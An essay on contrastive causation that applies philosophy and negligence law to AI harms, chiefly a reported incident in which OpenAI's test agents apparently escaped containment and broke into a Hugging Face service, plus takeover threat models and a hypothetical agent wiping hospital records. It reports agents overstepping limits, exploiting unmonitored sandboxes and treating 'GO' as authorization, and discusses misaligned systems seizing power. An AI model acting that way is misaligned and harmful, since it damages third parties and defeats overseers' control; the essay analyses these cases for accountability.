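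Most of the causal claims in the table could be true together. OpenAI itself is behind five of the accounts, if one counts the technical report on which Axios relied, and it accepts that its safeguards and its response to warnings contributed. The disagreement is mainly over which cause should come first in an account of the incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, a cybersecurity body, remarked early on that the public was hearing two narratives, each of which bent towards "what's good for its author". Hugging Face's chief executive, for example, concluded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models openly. (Whether a party may choose the contrast that suits it is a separate question.)

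Mowshowitz faults both OpenAI's oversight and the model itself. He calls the incident "a total lack of oversight" and says that OpenAI should have been watching a model under test more closely than others. He also insists that the model was misaligned, and that a company that expects to rely on its sandbox regularly has already lost.

### Did competition cause it?

The table does not include competitive pressure. OpenAI's August account does not mention rivals among the causes, and its technical report groups its lessons under security and alignment. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the role of the benchmark. None concerned competition, and the agreement excluded all other questions. So neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues set out to investigate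 whether OpenAI would have acted differently without rivals.

That silence about competition reflects what the investigators looked for. It would be evidence against competition having played a role only if they had examined how OpenAI made its decisions and found no sign that competition affected them. The silence also doesn't suggest that OpenAI was hiding something, since people who investigate a break-in normally start with the break-in itself.

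The case for blaming competition has to be made separately for each decision. It is weakest for OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards so that the models would not refuse dangerous tasks. The test was meant to find out what the models could do at their most capable, and a developer with no rivals would have had the same reason to switch the safeguards off. The main model was also not headed for release, so it had no launch date to meet.

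The case is stronger for the missing monitoring. Reading an agent's reasoning would not have hidden its abilities, so the test's purpose does not explain why nobody did so. Monitoring takes computing power, and OpenAI has since decided to devote much more to it. A company under less pressure might have done so sooner. But it might also have overlooked the tests, as OpenAI seems to have done. According to a press report that Mowshowitz quotes, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default.

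OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July also looks hasty, since it came two days after the company found that somebody had administrator access to one of its services. But a company in no hurry could have made the same decision if its responders had misunderstood the problem. The messages staff sent each other between 5 and 7 July could help distinguish haste from misunderstanding, particularly if anyone mentioned a deadline or a rival.

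Competition may also have shaped the model. OpenAI trained it to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents, and both abilities contributed to the attack. In a later post, Mowshowitz guesses that OpenAI is relying more heavily on this sort of training and that the training is producing more misalignment. Rivalry could push a company to train models this way, but customers would value persistent agents even if only one company sold them.

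OpenAI's statements suggest a possible motive for putting off safety measures. In July it announced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A developer in a race has a reason to put off safety measures if they slow its research, but that does not show that OpenAI acted on this reason. The evidence would have to come from the company's own records, as with the founders who had fixed their release date before any rival appeared.

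Comparing companies does not help much either. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers acted against their users' intentions. All these developers compete with one another. In Mackie's terms, competition belongs to the whole causal field, so comparing companies within that field cannot identify it as a cause. Competition could still have contributed to every incident. A better comparison would be with a developer that had no close rivals, or with the same company at a time when it felt less hurried.

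### The calls to slow down

After the incident, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' abilities, "including pacing capabilities when needed". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, saying "I think it is a good time to slow down" and calling getting safety right "more important than any company's momentum".

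Altman comes close to naming competition when he refers to momentum. But he says what should matter more from now on, not what OpenAI gave too much weight to in June. Someone can support a slower pace without believing that speed caused the break-in, since a pause gives engineers time to repair a sandbox whether the hole came from haste or bad luck. And even if hurry did cause OpenAI to leave its monitoring off, turning it on might prevent a repeat more easily than slowing down would.

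The pause shows that OpenAI thought its safeguards were behind its models, but it doesn't by itself show that racing caused the incident. A developer could close that gap by speeding up work on safeguards, slowing work on the models, or doing both, as OpenAI says it did when it moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The claim that racing caused the incident also assumes that the safeguards would have kept up if there had been less competition.

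### How an incident procedure chooses contrasts

Professional accident investigators usually follow a procedure that lists factors to consider, and each factor implies an alternative to compare with. For example, an investigator judging whether an agent's instructions were adequate is comparing them with adequate ones.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed such a list a year before the break-in. It has three kinds of factor:

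- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, the methods used to train it, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the tools and the information available.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Most of the causes named so far fit into one of Ezell and colleagues' three categories. The rewards for probing are a system factor, the impossible tasks and the flawed software service are contextual factors, and an agent's acceptance of "GO" as authorization is a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues regard cognitive errors as closest to the incident but as arising from system and contextual factors, so their procedure discourages investigators from stopping at the agent's behaviour.

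Some factors fit in two categories. An agent's reward, for example, is part of how developers built the agent, but it also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor in whichever category best helps to identify a fix. Mill might have called this capricious, but it at least follows a stated rule, which is to select causes by what somebody could change.

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue has no obvious place among the three. People at the company made it while the agents were already misbehaving, and it was not part of the agents' design, task or thinking. It would fit in the aviation system that partly inspired Ezell and colleagues, which classifies causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. An aviation investigator would have to ask about the supervisors, and might reach competitive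 pressure under "organizational influences", but only by asking why the organization worked as it did.

The evidence a procedure requires also limits which contrasts investigators can test. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to make them available to investigators. Investigators can learn from these records whether an agent misread its task, but probably not whether a manager was worried about a competitor.

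The law may require less detail. Ezell and colleagues point out that the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for reports on the "chain of events" behind an incident and for a "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not explained how to carry one out. An investigator could trace the chain in this case from the breach back to the unread reasoning, the restarted tests, the rewards in training and perhaps the race between companies. Where they stop depends on what they are willing to imagine being different, although the word "root" suggests that the chain has a natural beginning. OpenAI's account shows that a company left to choose will not necessarily stop at the cause that is least damaging to it, but a duty to report root causes would not oblige it to go back as far as its competitive position.

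The terms of a single investigation can have the same effect. OpenAI set the period for Wijk and colleagues' review at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. By then the tests had restarted, so the decision to restart them is part of the background to everything the reviewers saw, like the events before the fork in *AI 2027*. The agreed terms also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI asked for one question to be added, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. The question is fair, and the figures on unsolved tasks suggest that the answer is partly yes, but it is also the question that points most directly to people outside the company.

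Wijk and colleagues state these limits, and their findings about the agents are more detailed than OpenAI's. A reader could still get the impression that the incident was mostly about agents, because the reviewers were allowed to study only the agents.

Government investigators can set their own questions and demand internal documents. In November, Nguyen and colleagues listed open inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They observed that nearly everything the public knew by then came from OpenAI's report and its presentation at a security conference, the METR and Redwood review, and a post by Hugging Face. Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Those documents are the most likely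 place for investigators to find an answer about competition, if they look for one.

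## How liability law fixes the contrast

A court deciding who must pay for a harm has less freedom than an investigator to choose a contrast, because it starts from what the law required of the defendant. In negligence, the part of civil law that covers careless harm, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage.

A takeover might leave no courts to hear a claim, so a smaller disaster makes a better example. Suppose a developer with rivals close behind releases an AI agent without testing it. The agent is misaligned and wipes a hospital's records because that is the quickest way to finish a task, and the hospital sues. The table for the race model still applies, with "loss of the records" in place of "catastrophe".

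### Cause in fact and proximate cause

Lawyers in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States usually divide causation into two steps. The first, cause in fact, is whether the defendant's conduct made a difference to the harm, which courts mostly decide with the but-for test. The second, proximate cause, is whether the connection is close enough for the defendant to be liable. Suppose a man stabs a woman, who refuses treatment on religious grounds and dies. The stabbing is a cause in fact of her death, and whether he is legally responsible for it depends on proximate cause.

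The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* finds no clear test for proximate cause. Courts say the harm must not be too remote, unforeseeable or coincidental, as if these all meant the same thing. Some lawyers doubt that proximate cause concerns causation at all. According to Knobe and Shapiro, legal realists consider it a disguised question about responsibility.

According to the Encyclopedia, a later act usually breaks the chain of causation only if a responsible human did it voluntarily and very culpably. An AI agent is not a human, so if the developer argued that the agent wiped the records and the company did not, it would be asking for a new rule. The developer would have a better argument if a user had deliberately told the agent to wipe the records.

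The but-for test for cause in fact has no definite answer unless we state an alternative to the defendant's act. The Encyclopedia describes a defendant who negligently destroys a ship's life preserver, and a sailor who then drowns for lack of one. To apply the test, we remove the defendant's act, "but what are we to replace it with?" Perhaps heavy seas would have destroyed the life preserver anyway.

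### The lawful alternative

Schaffer (2010), in *Contrastive causation in the law*, argues that the law already supplies the alternatives. A court replaces the breach with lawful conduct and the injury with an outcome in which the plaintiff fares better. Schaffer therefore rewrites the but-for test as "if the defendant had acted lawfully, the plaintiff would have met a better fate." The full causal claim has his usual four terms: the breach, rather than lawful conduct, caused the injury, rather than the better outcome.

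The way courts apply the but-for test supports him. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, sets out four steps for a careful court. The court identifies the injury, identifies the negligent conduct, imagines that conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent, and asks whether that correction would probably have prevented the injury.

Take a speeding driver who hits a pedestrian. The result of each comparison depends on how far ahead the pedestrian stepped into the road.

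| | Pedestrian steps out well ahead | Pedestrian steps out just in front |
|---|---|---|
| **Speeding (what happened)** | injured | injured |
| **Driving at the limit** | unhurt | injured |
| **Not driving at all** | unhurt | unhurt |

The law compares speeding with driving at the limit, because the driver had a duty to keep to the limit but no duty to stay at home. Speeding therefore caused the injury only if the pedestrian stepped out well ahead of the car. The contrast on the effect matters too. If a slower car would have bruised the pedestrian instead of breaking a leg, speeding caused a broken leg rather than a bruise, which is enough for a "better fate".

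In *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability Under the Negligence Rule*, the economist Steven Shavell (2024) proposes comparing negligent driving with not driving, so that a negligent driver would pay if the accident would not have happened without the driving. Careful drivers would still pay nothing. He argues that the usual causal requirement can be hard to prove, which weakens the incentive to take care.

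Invented figures can illustrate Shavell's model. Driving slowly costs a driver $60 in lost time. Speeding causes $100 of expected harm that slower driving would prevent, and another $100 would occur at either speed. A speeding driver is liable for $100 under the law's comparison and $200 under Shavell's. If every valid claim succeeds, the driver slows down under either comparison, because both amounts exceed $60. If only half succeed, the driver expects to pay $50 or $100 for speeding, and slows down only under Shavell's comparison. After an AI takeover, the chance of a successful claim would probably be zero, and if so, neither comparison would give a developer any reason to take care. Liability can discourage risks of that size only indirectly, through claims for lesser harms that leave the courts able to function.

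Schaffer's formula sometimes counts too many things as causes. The Encyclopedia describes a speeding train that reaches a spot just as a tree falls there. If the train had kept to the speed limit, its passengers would have fared better, just as the driver in Lipton's example would have avoided the lorry if he had not sped earlier. The law does not impose liability for such coincidences, so a further rule must exclude the speeding, whether that rule is part of cause in fact or proximate cause.

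### Which lawful alternative?

There is often more than one way to obey the law. In the English case of *The Empire Jamaica*, shipowners hired an unlicensed pilot, who fell asleep on duty, and the ship crashed. The court held that the owners had breached their duty but that the breach had not caused the damage, since the pilot was generally competent and a licence would not have kept him awake. In earlier work, Schaffer explained the ruling by comparing the voyage with one under licensed officers. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, objects that the owners could also have obeyed the law by keeping the ship in port, where it would not have crashed. Schaffer had not explained why this was the wrong comparison.

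Broadbent's own account adapts Lipton's difference condition. The breach counts as a cause only if it is a difference between the actual case and a "legally appropriate foil", an imagined course of events in which the claimant escapes the harm. In an appropriate foil, the defendant merely fulfils the duty, and the claimant cannot insist on a particular way of fulfilling it that the duty does not require. The shipowners had no obligation to keep the ship in port, so the claimants could not rely on a foil in which it stayed there.

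He also imagines a country where being very drunk on the pavement breaches a duty to road users. Jane is walking home drunk when Richard's car swerves off the road and hits her. She would not have been hit if she had stayed off the street, so her breach seems to pass the but-for test. But she could also have met her duty by drinking less and walking in the same place, where Richard would still have hit her, so her breach did not cause the injury. Richard's breach did, because he had a duty to drive with care, and any ordinary way of doing that would have kept him on the road.

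In effect, Broadbent's rule counts a breach of duty as a cause of the harm only if every realistic way of meeting the duty would have avoided the harm. Northcott's rule for sets of contrasts is similar, but when only some members of a set lead to the other outcome, Northcott says causation is not well defined. Under Broadbent's rule, the defendant wins such cases. That suits a court, which has to reach a verdict and normally makes the claimant prove the case.

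This account also separates law from fact. The choice of foil is a legal question, which a court answers from statutes, precedents and policy. The court then uses evidence to decide whether the breach is a difference between the foil and the actual case. The legal scholar Richard Wright objects to mixing law and fact because he thinks causation is an empirical matter that courts can keep apart from policy. Broadbent replies that courts already have to make a legal decision about which causal test to use when the but-for test fails. The reply is convincing, and it doesn't mean that judges can invent causes. If a court decides that the developer should have tested the agent, it still needs evidence that a test would have found the flaw.

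Schaffer raised a counterexample to Broadbent's account. A fraudulent doctor happens to give an effective treatment, and the patient lives a month longer than conventional medicine would have allowed. The fraud is a difference between the actual case and lawful treatment, so it seems to count as a cause. Broadbent accepts that the fraud caused the patient to die later, but argues that a claim would fail because an extra month of life is not damage.

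### The hospital's claim

If the developer had a duty to test the agent before release, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had tested it. If a test would have exposed the flaw and led the developer to withhold the agent, then the failure to test caused the hospital to lose its records rather than keep them. The developer's rivals are just as close behind in both cases, and the agent is just as misaligned before the test, so the court treats the competition and the misalignment as background.

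The hospital could still lose if the agent would have behaved well in any test, because the missing test would then resemble the pilot's missing licence. The hospital also has to show that a test would *probably* have prevented the loss, which usually means a chance above 50%. If a test had a 40% chance of catching the flaw, the claim would fail under the ordinary rule, even though skipping the test raised the risk. Some courts relax this requirement by asking whether the breach affected the chance of the harm.

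A developer could still use competitive pressure as a defence. Robertson describes a man who hurts himself by misusing a product and sues the manufacturer for not warning him. He will probably lose if he admits that he would not have read a warning. A developer could say that it would have released the agent whatever a test had found, because its rivals were so close. This defence might work if the duty was only to run a test. If the duty included withholding an agent that failed, the court would have to imagine that the developer had withheld it, however strong the pressure.

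If the duty was instead to supply a system without defects, as under some forms of product liability, the contrast is an equally hurried release of an aligned agent. Misalignment is then the defect that caused the loss, and the missing test hardly matters. But if nobody knew how to build an aligned agent of this kind, the developer could have met the duty only by not supplying an agent. By Broadbent's rule, the contrast would then be no release, which is closer to a cautious deployment than to the release of an aligned agent.

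Liability law tends to leave out competitive pressure because it is no one's breach of duty. The hospital might have kept its records if the rivals had been further behind, but the rivals did nothing wrong by being close. A group of companies can still be liable together for harm that none of them could have prevented alone. In the 1904 New York case *Warren v. Parkhurst*, 26 mill owners each put a trivial amount of pollution into a creek, and together they ruined it. The court held them liable by treating them as if they had acted together. Critch's production web is similar, since no single company's automation makes a difference. But the mills were polluting someone else's water, while competition between companies is normally lawful. Claimants would therefore need to identify something each company did wrong, such as no longer checking its own system.

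Backup causes are a problem for Schaffer's formula. In the Alabama case of *Saunders System v. Adams*, a company leased out a car without working brakes to a driver who never tried to brake. Either party could have said that doing its duty would have made no difference, and the court's reasoning excused both. The hospital could face the same problem if the developer supplied an agent with a broken off switch and a contractor who should have switched it off never tried. The legal scholar William Prosser thought the ruling in *Saunders* was badly wrong. He proposed holding each party liable for destroying the injured person's claim against the other, which changes the effect being explained from the injury to the loss of a lawsuit. Robertson finds little support for this among judges.

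Courts are firmer when one cause takes effect before another could. If a defendant's fire burns down a house shortly before another fire would have reached it, the defendant is still liable. Likewise, a developer whose system did harm could not expect to escape liability just because a rival's system would have done the same harm a month later. Schaffer's claim that the law uses contrasts therefore fits legal practice better than the simple test he offers for them does.

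### Duties on frontier developers

Several recent laws impose duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, and each duty suggests a contrast. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), California's act, New York's amended RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to "assess and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage ...". They often also require developers to report on their models and on incidents.

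Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Under the act, large developers must "create, implement, publish, and annually update a frontier AI framework" that covers catastrophic risks and how to reduce them, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). They must also pay for yearly independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York do not require these. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

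| Duty | What a court would imagine instead | The breach caused the harm if |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish and implement a safety framework** | a release that followed the framework | the framework would have stopped or changed the release |
| **Publish risk assessments before deployment** | a release with the results made public | someone would have acted on the results in time |
| **Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois)** | a release by an audited developer | an audit would have led to a correction in time |
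| **Report serious incidents** | an earlier incident reported | the report would have led someone to intervene |

These duties mostly concern procedure and disclosure, so a court would usually select a missing report, assessment or audit as the breach. It would treat misalignment as part of the background, as it would under a duty to test. SB 315 comes fairly close to making a tested release the contrast. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. But if the duty covers only disclosure, a developer could argue that it would have published a bad result, released the model anyway and caused the same harm.

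The duty to implement a framework could be more demanding, depending on what the developer has written in it. If the developer promised to withhold any model that fails a particular test, a court could clearly compare releasing a failing model with withholding it. A promise to take test results into account would not give the court a clear comparison, because the developer could keep that promise and still release the model. A developer that writes its own framework therefore helps choose the contrast a court may later use against it.

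A court might not consider these comparisons in a case under the Illinois act itself. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the bill gave private parties no right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The state could presumably penalize a developer for failing to publish a framework without showing that the failure had caused any harm. The hospital would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, in which a court might treat the act as evidence of what a careful developer does.

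### Harm and the default

A duty specifies what the defendant should have done, but it does not always specify how well off the claimant should have been. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with this by combining contrastive causation with a default level of welfare. They give each outcome a value between 0 and 1 for the person affected. An event harms the person if it meets two conditions:

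1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. The event rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The causal part uses a version of Halpern's definition of causation. Like Miller's, this definition lets one hold other facts fixed, so an event can count as a cause of harm even if there was a backup. For "strict harm", Beckers and colleagues also require that the alternative would not have led to something even worse when nothing else is held fixed.

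Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Being unhurt is worth 1 to him, this injury 0.5, and the more serious injury from hitting the stationary car 0. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him. This result depends on imagining that the car did not steer into the fence while holding fixed that it never hit the stationary car. That is odd, because the stationary car was straight ahead, and the condition for strict harm corrects for it. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more seriously, so the car did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he could have, then the car did strictly harm him relative to the option of alerting him. If the default were 0.5 or lower, the car would not have harmed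 him.

The default also determines whether someone has harmed a person or only failed to benefit them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so the default is that he doesn't get them, and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default could be that he gets them, and Batman would then harm him by keeping them, even though the causal structure is the same.

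A takeover that left people rich and safe would raise the same question. Suppose that, on an invented scale, life before advanced AI is worth 0.5, life after the takeover is worth 0.7, and life with an aligned system would have been worth 1. Releasing a misaligned rather than an aligned system caused people to get 0.7 rather than 1, so the causal condition holds whatever the default is.

| Default | Value | Did the release harm people? |
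|---|---|---|
| **Life before advanced AI** | 0.5 | no |
| **Life with an aligned system** | 1 | yes |

A developer might defend the default of 0.5 by saying that people are better off than before. Someone who thinks people are entitled to govern themselves would set the default above 0.7, however rich the takeover had made them. If the takeover killed everyone, its value would be 0, and any default above 0 would make it a harm. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and consider this flexibility an advantage. Two parties can use their definition to identify exactly where they disagree, but a court would still need a reason to prefer one default to the other.

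Jonathan Richens and colleagues compare what someone did with a default action, which is what that person would normally be expected to do, instead of using a default level of welfare. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor may follow every guideline and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. A developer might likewise run every required test and release an agent whose flaw no test could have found. If the default action is to run the tests and release the agent, the developer did that, so it did no harm by Richens and colleagues' account. If the default is instead that the hospital keeps its records, the release harmed the hospital, although a negligence claim would fail because the developer had breached no duty.

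## Whether any contrast has priority

A court takes its contrast from the defendant's legal duty. In the other cases, the contrast came from something else, and people who used different contrasts identified different causes.

| Case | What fixed the contrast | Alternative to the harm | Cause selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race model** | the investigator's question | a cautious deployment, or a safe release | competitive pressure, or misalignment |
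| ***AI 2027*** | the authors' choice of where to put the fork | the slowdown ending | the committee's vote |
| **Production web** | the remedy each researcher had in mind | human survival | mainly competition for Critch, misalignment for Christiano |
| **Hugging Face break-in** | each party's aims, or an inquiry's procedure and terms | contained agents, better-behaved agents or an earlier halt | weak containment, misalignment or management's decisions |
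| **Hospital's lost records** | the developer's legal duty | records that survive thanks to a test | the missing test |

Someone could accept the whole table and still think that one contrast is the right one, and that an inquiry using another would miss the real cause. Philosophers disagree about what determines which alternatives count. The race model is a good test of their answers because we know all its facts. In that model, low pressure would have led to a cautious deployment, and an aligned system would have led to a safe release.

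### The question under discussion

Schaffer thinks the contrasts come from the question that people are discussing. As a causal contextualist, he thinks a sentence such as "Competitive pressure caused the takeover" can be true in one conversation and false in another about the same events. The sentence is true when investigators are asking why there was no cautious deployment, and false when they are asking why there was no safe release. Neither question is more correct, so neither cause has priority.

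Schaffer's opponents, called invariantists, reply that the sentence is true in both conversations but unhelpful in one. They rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers expect one another's remarks to be relevant, so a true but irrelevant remark sounds wrong. Schaffer gives three arguments that relevance cannot be the whole explanation.

Irrelevant truths do not sound false. Kierkegaard described a madman who keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!" His listeners conclude that he is mad, not that the earth is some other shape. But in the railway switch example, it sounds false to say that choosing the local track rather than the express caused the passengers to arrive.

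Another argument is that speakers deny causal claims outright. After a car crash, an engineer says the poor road caused the accident, and a detective who wants to focus on the drunk driver says it didn't. If the engineer's claim were true but irrelevant, the detective's denial would be false and just as irrelevant, so he would have no reason to make it. Schaffer adapts this argument from the philosopher Sarah McGrath.

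He also points out that people can usually cancel what they have only implied. A referee who praises only a philosopher's handwriting implies that she is bad at philosophy, but he can add that he doesn't mean this. But if a forest ranger says that oxygen caused the fire, her claim still sounds wrong even if she adds that she doesn't mean to suggest that the lightning played no role.

The argument from denials is the strongest of these. The sentence in the switch example states its contrast, so an invariantist can agree that it is false and dispute only sentences that leave the contrast out. Cancelling the suggestion also seems to work for the takeover. "Competitive pressure caused it, though I don't mean to suggest that misalignment played no role" sounds natural, even as a reply to someone who asked about alignment. Schaffer does not regard the three arguments as decisive.

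He also admits a gap in his theory. In his theory, a causal claim needs one contrast for the cause and another for the effect, but a conversation usually has only one question under discussion. Linguists often treat a question as a set of possible answers. If John, Billy and Mary are the only suspects, "Who ate the cookies?" has eight possible answers, from all of them to none. Such a set can supply alternatives to one event, but it may not supply them for both the cause and the effect.

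Sometimes the context supplies no contrast. Suppose a king has eaten soup and died, and people are asking whether the two events are connected. They aren't asking what else he might have eaten or what else might have happened to him. Schaffer wonders whether every causal claim brings a double question, "What happened, and why?", but he has no independent evidence that it does, and he writes, "I do not know how to solve these problems".

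Asking why there was a takeover rather than a cautious deployment also supplies a contrast for the effect but not for the cause. One listener may imagine low pressure, and another may imagine a developer that resisted high pressure. Both the pressure and the developer's decision could therefore answer the same question in the race model.

### Causes whatever anyone asks

Invariantists hold that pressure and misalignment are both causes of the takeover, whatever question is being asked. In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, Montminy and Russo (2015) define causation in a way that has this result. Roughly, one event causes another if both happen and at least one relevant alteration of the first would have led to something significantly different from the second. An alteration is an alternative that did not happen, much like one of Schaffer's contrasts. But which alterations are relevant depends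 on the facts of the case and on general human norms, and does not change from one conversation to the next.

The complete absence of an event is always a relevant alteration, and so is anything between the event and its absence. If an assassin puts 10 milligrams of poison in someone's coffee, the relevant alterations include 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams and none.

A factor is a cause if at least one relevant alteration to it leads to a significantly different outcome, even if other alterations make no difference. Removing either the pressure or the misalignment leads to something significantly different from a takeover, so both are causes. An investigator who says that pressure was not a cause is wrong, even if nobody asked about pressure.

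The factor that people call *the* cause does change with the conversation. Montminy and Russo think that much of Schaffer's evidence reflects this, because people often say "c caused e" when they mean that c was the cause. The forest rangers would reject "Oxygen caused the fire", but they would probably not object to "Oxygen was a cause of the fire", even if they found it pointless.

They also answer the argument from denials, although they develop the answer for sentences with a stressed word. In Britain it is illegal to drive on the right at noon, but saying so with the stress on "at noon" sounds false, because it suggests that driving on the right is legal at other times. People can even deny it by saying, "It's driving on the right that is illegal, not driving on the right *at noon*." Few would conclude that the meaning of "illegal" depends on the conversation. Listeners add something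 to the sentence's literal meaning and then judge the result. Someone who says "Competitive pressure didn't cause the takeover, misalignment did" may similarly convey that pressure did not make the system dangerous, which is true in the race model.

They reply that Schaffer changes the facts as well as the conversation in the railway example. If the switch was on "broken" and somebody moved it to "local", the move plainly helped the passengers to arrive, whatever anyone expected. If "broken" was never a real possibility, the setting arguably did not cause them to arrive, and again the conversation is irrelevant. People who disagree about a takeover may likewise be assuming different facts, for example about whether the developer would have waited under less pressure.

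Montminy and Russo then use the example of the king's soup against Schaffer. Schaffer says that "Oxygen caused the fire" is not true when the rangers say it, because they take the oxygen for granted and have no alternative to it in mind. But the people discussing the king take it for granted that he ate the soup. By the same reasoning, they could not truly say that the soup caused his death, even if it was poisoned. Schaffer might reply that they would naturally think of the king's not eating the soup, but then the rangers should be able to think of a forest without oxygen.

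Another of their examples concerns an assassin who puts 5 milligrams of poison in a victim's coffee after considering 10. Either dose would have been fatal. Even if the larger dose is the only alternative anyone has mentioned, nobody would deny that the 5 milligrams were a cause of the victim's death. Yet on Schaffer's view, the denial should be true in that conversation.

A takeover could produce the same odd result. Suppose a race between two rivals ended in a takeover, an all-out race would have done so too, and an inquiry considers no other alternative. On Schaffer's account, the inquiry could truly report that the two-rival race was not a cause. Montminy and Russo are right to find this kind of result unacceptable. The race should not stop counting as a cause just because the inquiry failed to consider a world without one.

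But the two sides agree on more than you would expect from their labels, as the next table shows. The invariantist verdict on the sentence with a stated contrast is extrapolated from what Montminy and Russo say about similar sentences.

| Sentence about the race model | Schaffer | Montminy and Russo |
|---|---|---|
| **"Pressure caused the takeover", in a discussion of cautious deployment** | true | true |
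| **"Pressure caused the takeover", in a discussion of safe release** | false | true |
| **"High rather than low pressure caused a takeover rather than a safe release"** | false | false |
| **"Pressure was the cause of the takeover"** | depends on the conversation | depends on the conversation |

They disagree only about a sentence that leaves out its contrast, and nobody would learn anything new about the takeover by settling that disagreement. Invariantism also gives neither factor priority, because it ranks both equally with each other and with the chips and the company's founding meeting.

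### Alternatives that some norm requires

In contextualism, the alternatives that matter are the salient ones, which people have in mind, while in invariantism they are the relevant ones, whether or not anyone has thought of them. The difference is clearest for omissions. Byron promised to water his neighbour's plant but didn't, and the plant died. Chris could also have saved it, but he had made no promise. Hardly anyone would call Chris's inaction a cause, and mentioning him does not change this.

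McGrath explains the difference by what is normal, meaning what is supposed to happen. The standards for this vary widely. A lack of rain in June can cause grass to turn yellow because June is usually wet, and an alarm clock's silence can cause someone to be late because alarm clocks are supposed to ring. Byron's inaction counts as a cause and Chris's does not, because only Byron was supposed to water the plant. Montminy and Russo adopt this account and add that any kind of norm is enough to make an alternative relevant.

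Both contrasts are relevant in the race model. A cautious deployment is relevant because moral and prudential norms require a developer to be careful with a system it may not be able to control. An aligned system is also relevant, since a functional norm requires a product to work as its makers intend. The account does not rank these kinds of norm.

Different norms can favour different contrasts. If every developer releases its systems in a hurry, for example, caution is statistically abnormal but morally required. Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock have suggested that which norm applies then depends on the conversation. Montminy and Russo disagree. In their example, someone lets her flowers die because her sick mother needs her. She had a stronger reason to go to her mother, but her failure to water the flowers was still a cause of their death, since she had some reason to water them. A developer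 might similarly claim that it had to release its system before a less careful rival did. Even if that was the stronger reason, the developer still had a reason to wait, so waiting remains a relevant alternative.

Ranking the contrasts by how important the norms behind them are would not help much. The norm against endangering everyone is more important than the norm that software should work, but releasing a misaligned system that can take power violates both.

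Schaffer suspects that "normal" depends on the conversation, because forest rangers and visitors from Venus may have different ideas of what is normal. Montminy and Russo reply that they mean general human interests, not those of the people talking. This reply works for promises and alarm clocks but is less convincing for a new technology. Whether it is statistically normal to delay the release of a powerful AI system depends on which systems and years one counts, and people with different purposes will count differently.

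Norms do exclude some alternatives. A rival company could have prevented the takeover by sabotaging the developer's data centre, but no norm required this, so its failure to act was not a cause. Norms exclude fewer alternatives to actual events than to omissions, because on Montminy and Russo's account the absence of an actual event is always relevant.

### Alternatives that could have happened

A contrast may also be too far-fetched. *Contrastive Causation*, the slides of a philosophy talk, describes a speaker who eats a full English breakfast and later gives his talk. If he had died in a meteorite shower instead of eating breakfast, he would not have given the talk. By Schaffer's rough test, his eating breakfast rather than dying caused him to give the talk rather than not give it, which is absurd.

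The slides conclude that a contrastive theory needs an account of which contrasts are admissible. They propose that admissibility depends partly on the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people in the case, and partly on what the analyst presupposes and values. They add that, once a theory includes all this context, stating the contrasts is redundant. That may be true for people who share a context, but readers of an accident report often do not share its writers' assumptions, so stating the contrast still helps them.

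Woodward answers that an alternative must be a "serious possibility". Kowalenko explains in *Manipulationism, Ceteris Paribus Laws, and the Bugbear of Background Knowledge* that this takes more than logical or physical possibility, and that judging it requires background knowledge. For example, the laws of physics allow an aligned system, but we would also need to know whether any developer could have built one in time.

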